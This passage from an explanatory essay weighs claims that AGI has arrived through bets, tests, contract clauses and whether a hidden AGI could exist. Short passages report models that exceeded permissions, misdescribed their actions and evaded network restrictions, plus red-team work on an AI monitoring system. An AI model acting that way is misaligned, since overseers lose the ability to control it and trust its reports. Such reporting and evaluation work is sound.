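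People can write down a test's conditions and still change their minds about what meeting them would mean. Metaculus also renamed the weaker question, which it originally published as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A system that met the conditions would have counted as an AGI under the old title but only as "weakly general" under the new one.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

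Gary Marcus expects less from LLMs than Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
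2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the *New York Times*, without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
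6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-standard books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-standard screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries that change a field, with little or no human help.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

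If AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges decides the result. Using a separate system for each task isn't allowed, but developers may adapt a system to a task if the cost is modest. The suggested limit is $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

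Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They did not agree that doing seven or fewer would show that it hadn't, and the list couldn't support that conclusion. They describe four of the tasks as ones an ordinary adult might manage, two as needing an expert, and four as at the limit of human ability. A talented lawyer who also writes flawless software might therefore do six, but would still have to produce work of Pulitzer and Oscar standard to reach eight. A commenter on their post objected that tasks 7, 8 and 9 verge on superintelligence. That objection is fair if someone uses the list to deny that an AGI exists, but Marcus and Brundage did not agree to use it that way.

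Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a way to make Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" more concrete. But the list came out the year before their definition, and very few well-educated adults can write a screenplay that deserves an Oscar. Roytburg also quotes Basil Halperin, an economist who thinks AI is nowhere near AGI by this standard. In his own, more modest experiment, he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. That is useful evidence about reliability on an ordinary chore, though GPT-5.6 is older than Astra.

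The judges haven't announced any results. On 6 September 2026, three days after its launch, Marcus estimated that Astra might do one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. He has an interest in a low count, but the public evidence doesn't clearly establish a much higher one.

Task 10 has the best claim to having been completed. Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, and Claude helped do the same for the Riemann hypothesis. But after a mathematician raised concerns about the wording, Marcus and Brundage made the task more specific, and it now requires a system to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The two successes don't show that a system could do that with ordinary papers.

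For task 4, Astra learned the small puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 with fewer moves than most people, but "almost any new video game" also includes games with fast action, long stories and hundreds of controls to learn. For task 9, the Navier–Stokes proof is a major discovery, but the judges would have to decide whether it changed its field, and whether OpenAI's staff gave more than "little" help when they chose the problem and moved agents between groups. The project may also have used more than $1 million of computing.

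The other tasks are harder to assess because they require near-perfect work. A model that regularly writes good legal briefs may still fail task 5 if it occasionally invents a case. The judges have to rely on taste to assess the books and screenplays.

Even if Astra could do tasks 4 and 10, a different, unreleased OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes. It is unclear whether the rule against "10 completely separate systems" allows two or three. The judges may also consider how general the successful systems are, which leaves them to settle part of the original question at the end.

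Marcus forecast in *2025 in AI predictions* that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Early that year, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%, based on only 54 forecasters. At the odds he accepted, he needed a chance of about 91% to break even.

### The coffee test

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware. The coffee test, by contrast, requires a physical task. Scientific American describes it as a proposal, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, that AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

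An adult visitor finds this easy but has to solve many small problems. The coffee might be in a cupboard, a tin or the freezer. The visitor has to tell whether the object by the sink is a filter machine or a cafetière, notice if the jug is dirty, and use kitchen paper if the filters have run out. An engineer can't prepare a robot for each of these details, because the home is unfamiliar.

No robot is publicly known to have passed this test. Machines already make coffee in cafés, but their ingredients and equipment are always in the same place. The robot that tidied unfamiliar homes in 2025 came closer, though it sometimes failed at chores simpler than making coffee.

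The test is too vague to settle an argument. It doesn't specify how many homes a robot must visit, how long it may take or how much it may break. A robot trained to make coffee in thousands of kitchens might also pass without being able to make toast, while a person paralysed from the neck down would fail even if they knew exactly what to do.

Testers could separate the thinking from the movement by having a volunteer take a camera into strangers' kitchens and do only what an AI system told them. If the volunteer made coffee in most homes, the system would have shown that it could handle an unfamiliar kitchen, and its remaining problem would be controlling a robot. This version would also be fairer under definitions of AGI that exclude physical skill.

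### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a practical reason to define AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built it. The press reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

This is probably the worst of these tests as a measure of intelligence, because a company's profit depends on its prices, its competitors and the cost of electricity. An AGI that OpenAI gave away for free would never qualify, whereas a narrow program with no competitors might.

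In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a panel of independent experts to check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue "until the expert panel verifies AGI". OpenAI published the same terms, along with a limit on how much computing Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before any declaration. The panel was a sensible idea, because a declaration stood to save OpenAI money at Microsoft's expense. But the companies didn't publish the definition the experts would apply, so nobody else could check a system against it.

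On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 27 April, they stopped tying OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft to AGI. Microsoft (2026) expects the payments to continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* uses the same words. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products also has a fixed end date in 2032.

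Willison, a software developer who had followed the clause for years, took this to mean that it no longer applied, as did the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026). Brockman confirmed in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Descriptions of the partnership that still include an expert panel, such as Fletcher and Vu Khan's, fit the October 2025 agreement but not the current one.

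The change also affects how much weight to give OpenAI's recent statements. Before April, a formal declaration of AGI could have ended the payments to Microsoft, but only if the expert panel approved it. When Brockman welcomed the AGI era in September, his statement did not affect the contract and did not need expert approval.

Halperin prefers a different financial signal, the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. In 2023 he co-wrote an analysis of what this rate implied about advanced AI. He argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes part of this to AI companies' spending. However, Roytburg reports that Halperin cited a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found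 that long-term US government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases.

Nobody can fake this signal with a clever harness, but it measures the growth that investors expect. They could be wrong, or they could believe that a system is an AGI and still expect companies to take decades to use it well.

### Tests that nobody has tried on Astra

The AGI Society, which is associated with the main research conference on AGI, compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It published the comparison, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), on 10 September, a week after the launch. The Society noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

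Several of the older proposals ask for much more than a benchmark does:

- The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it.
- The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university, attend the same classes as people and earn a degree.
- The Employment Test, by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, measures what share of ordinary human jobs a machine can do.

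AGI Society lists Astra's scores on many newer tests, including ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath, OSWorld 2.0, which tests tasks on a computer (72.6%), and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very difficult academic questions (57.2%). But its table has only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. It also notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed aspects of general intelligence, and warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof.

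Astra might easily pass some of the tests for which it has no results. The Lovelace Test may be a poor one anyway, since developers already struggle to explain much of what LLMs produce. But without these results, people who say Astra is an AGI and people who say it isn't are both relying on a small part of the evidence that researchers once thought they would need.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Australian Computer Society that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. He is right that no single kind of task is enough. The Metaculus questions and the Marcus–Brundage list avoid this problem by combining several kinds, but they take so much work to run that nobody has yet published a complete attempt.

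Expense doesn't explain every gap. Jones and Bergen offered their online participants $13.75 each, so repeating that half of their Turing test with Astra would cost about $2,200 in participant payments.

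## Whether an AGI could exist without the public knowing

Astra is available to customers, so anyone with a few thousand dollars could test it. Only people given access by OpenAI can test the stronger model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The traditional claim is only that no AGI has existed "as far as is known", and AI companies know much more about their unreleased models than the public does.

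### How far internal models run ahead

OpenAI began training the Navier–Stokes model on 28 August 2026, six days before it launched Astra, so it was already training what it considers a better model when Brockman welcomed the AGI era. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reports that the internal model scored nearly 48% at its best on a selection of open mathematics problems, almost three times Astra's best result.

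The public learned about that model after only 11 days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, by 1 August an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, and Altman had demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington. OpenAI began releasing it to customers on 3 September, at least a month after it had a working version.

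OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. For the last five weeks before the announcement, people used GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine without being told which model it was. If GPT-4 was a limited AGI, one existed for about seven months before the public could have known.

Companies never release some of the models they develop. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model exceeded its permissions and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A company could keep an AGI internal over similar safety concerns, without intending to hide it.

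OpenAI had another unreleased model at the time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a research model that got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI said this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls Astra the first "externally released" model to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model reached that threshold earlier.

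These dates come from announcements and leaks, so they may not be typical. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on governing such models, describes a "significant information gap" about them.

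### A better model or a different kind of system

OpenAI is known to have had LLMs somewhat stronger than the ones it sells. But no public evidence suggests that anyone has secretly built a far more capable system, such as one that could join a company, learn the work over several months and do it as well as a good employee.

OpenAI has published one measurement that helps gauge its internal models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The test text was a sample of OpenAI's own code, and the figures are logarithms, where lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 when models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. If these are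 natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next piece of code rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% when models began solving those problems.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a huge improvement in perplexity from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. This fits the idea that the unreleased model is a better version of a familiar kind of system. But perplexity is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. A model that could retain what it learned from week to week might have the same perplexity as one that couldn't.

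The public therefore knows that the Navier–Stokes model exists, but hardly anyone knows how general it is. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the proof. Likewise, Astra's failures don't prove that a stronger model would fail at the same things. OpenAI's announcement describes the internal model's mathematical work and doesn't claim that the model can retain what it learns or do a whole job. So anyone who thinks Astra falls short of AGI because it lacks those abilities has no particular reason to think the internal model has them.

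### What a hidden AGI would leave behind

A hidden AGI would probably leave several kinds of trace, some much easier to notice than others.

| Trace | How visible it would be |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity | High if someone built a large new data centre. Low if the project used part of an existing one |
| Electricity | High for a new site that uses as much power as a town. It wouldn't reveal what the computers were doing |
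| Hiring | Moderate. Outsiders can see job advertisements and notice when well-known researchers stop publishing |
| Unexplained products or discoveries | High if the owner sold or published them. Low if it used them quietly, for example to trade shares |
| Accidents | Moderate. A system that reaches the internet can affect people outside the company |
| Leaks | High over several years in a large company. Lower in a small team or a military project |
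| Outside evaluators' reports | High for the models that evaluators can test. None for the rest |

The need for computing and electricity would be good evidence against a secret project by an unknown organisation, but weak evidence against one at a leading AI company, since these companies already have enormous data centres. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text, while they worked on Navier–Stokes. That would cost $6.5 million at $50 per million tokens, the price Live Science gives for Astra's output. The internal model may be more expensive to run, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people could still do this without a noticeable change in its electricity use. The Decoder reports that generating the ten results from August would have cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices.

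Rumours travel quickly between AI companies. Willison reports that two people, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had their breakthrough on fluid equations on 15 August, and that OpenAI, a rival, had heard something about it by 1 September. The rumour was wrong, because the pair hadn't solved either of the Millennium problems in it. A rumour that a company has AGI could be just as unreliable.

Cases like this make secrecy look harder than it is, because the secrets that companies keep don't appear in the record. Governments have kept some very large secrets. Britain built Colossus, an electronic computer for breaking German codes, during the Second World War and didn't acknowledge it until the 1970s, so for about 30 years histories of computing were wrong about which machines came first. The atomic bomb project was less well hidden. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists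 had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal use produces none of the signals that a public release does, such as user reports and independent research. This is correct, but an internal model's behavior can still bring it to public attention. For example, the public knows that an internal research model contacted a chatbot because OpenAI reported the incident.

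### Whether someone could have built one decades ago

A secret AGI from before the era of large computing clusters is much less credible. Training GPT-3, which is only a borderline case of a limited AGI, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. The fastest publicly known supercomputer in late 2000 could do about 5 trillion calculations a second, so it would have needed roughly 2,000 years to train GPT-3. Even with a method 100 times more efficient, a secret team would have needed about 20 years on that machine. The team would also have struggled to find enough text, because much less writing was available in digital form.

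This doesn't rule out an AGI that worked in a completely different way. The human brain uses only about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't seem to require a data center. But its builders would have had to discover a method that thousands of researchers have since failed to find, even with far better computers and decades more published work.

Major discoveries have been kept secret before. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The agency didn't reveal this until 1997, but academics in the United States made the same discovery independently within a few years of GCHQ. If a secret group had found an easy route to AGI in 1995, somebody else would probably have found it by now.

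### How much should finding nothing count?

Suppose someone thinks, before looking for any traces, that there is a 5% chance that a hidden AGI exists. They also think that if one did exist, there would be an 80% chance that outsiders would have noticed it by now. Both numbers are only for illustration. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that fit these beliefs:

1. A hidden AGI exists in 50 of them.
2. Outsiders have noticed it in 40 of those 50, which leaves 10 where it exists and nobody has noticed.
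3. No hidden AGI exists in the other 950, so there is nothing to notice.
4. Outsiders have found nothing in 10 + 950 = 960 worlds, and a hidden AGI exists in 10 of them.

The probability of a hidden AGI is now 10/960, or about 1%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which gives the general formula:

P(hidden AGI, given that nobody has noticed one) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Here p is the starting probability and d is the chance that outsiders would have noticed. The formula assumes that there are no false alarms. With p at 5%, the result depends on d as follows:

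| Chance that outsiders would have noticed | Probability of a hidden AGI after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

If outsiders had no chance of noticing an AGI, finding nothing would not be evidence against one. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 20% and kept the 80% chance of detection would end at just under 5%. A person who chose 5% because they had never heard of a secret AGI has already accounted for the lack of reports, so lowering the estimate again for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

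Outsiders should be more likely to notice a hidden AGI the longer it exists. If they had a 15% chance of noticing it in any given month, they would have an 86% chance of noticing it within a year. If the initial probability that such a system existed were 5%, finding no sign of it would lower that probability to about 0.7% for a year-old system, but only to 4.3% for a month-old one. Finding nothing is therefore decent evidence against an AGI built in 2024 and very weak evidence against one finished last month.

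The calculation doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes model, because outsiders have already noticed it. They would have to test it to find out whether it is an AGI.

### What disclosure and outside testing could establish

Current rules would give regulators some of the information they need. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state summaries every quarter. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives these summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to verify the summaries. The law also protects some employees who report problems. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register but not to list their internal systems. In the European Union, companies must provide a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market, but the main document covering internal systems is a much more general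 safety framework.

These rules are about danger, and none requires companies to report how general a model is. A company could truthfully report that an internal model posed little risk without mentioning that it could do almost any job. Charnock and colleagues propose additional disclosures that would be more useful here. Developers would explain how internal models differ from public ones, how long the internal models work without human direction, and what share of the company's internal computing they use. Developers would also publish or report benchmark scores after each major update, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

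Outside evaluators have already had some access to AI companies' internal systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found new weaknesses. British and American government testers have examined unreleased versions of safety filters at Anthropic and OpenAI. These evaluators were testing safeguards, not how general a model is. With similar access, they could give OpenAI's strongest internal model a set of unfamiliar games, a few complete freelance projects and a month of office work in which it had to remember what people told it. The results could settle whether the model met a stated definition of AGI without the company having to release it or reveal how it worked.

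Testing one model wouldn't rule out others, but an auditor could look for them by comparing the company's total use of computing with the amount used by its listed models. If the company had used 100 million chip-hours in three months and the listed models accounted for only 70 million, the auditor would ask what the other 30 million were for. This would work best for large training runs, since a small one might not noticeably change the total.

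Companies would have to accept such checks or governments would have to impose them. OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models become, with perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify who would check that companies complied. A secret government project would be even harder to inspect. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.
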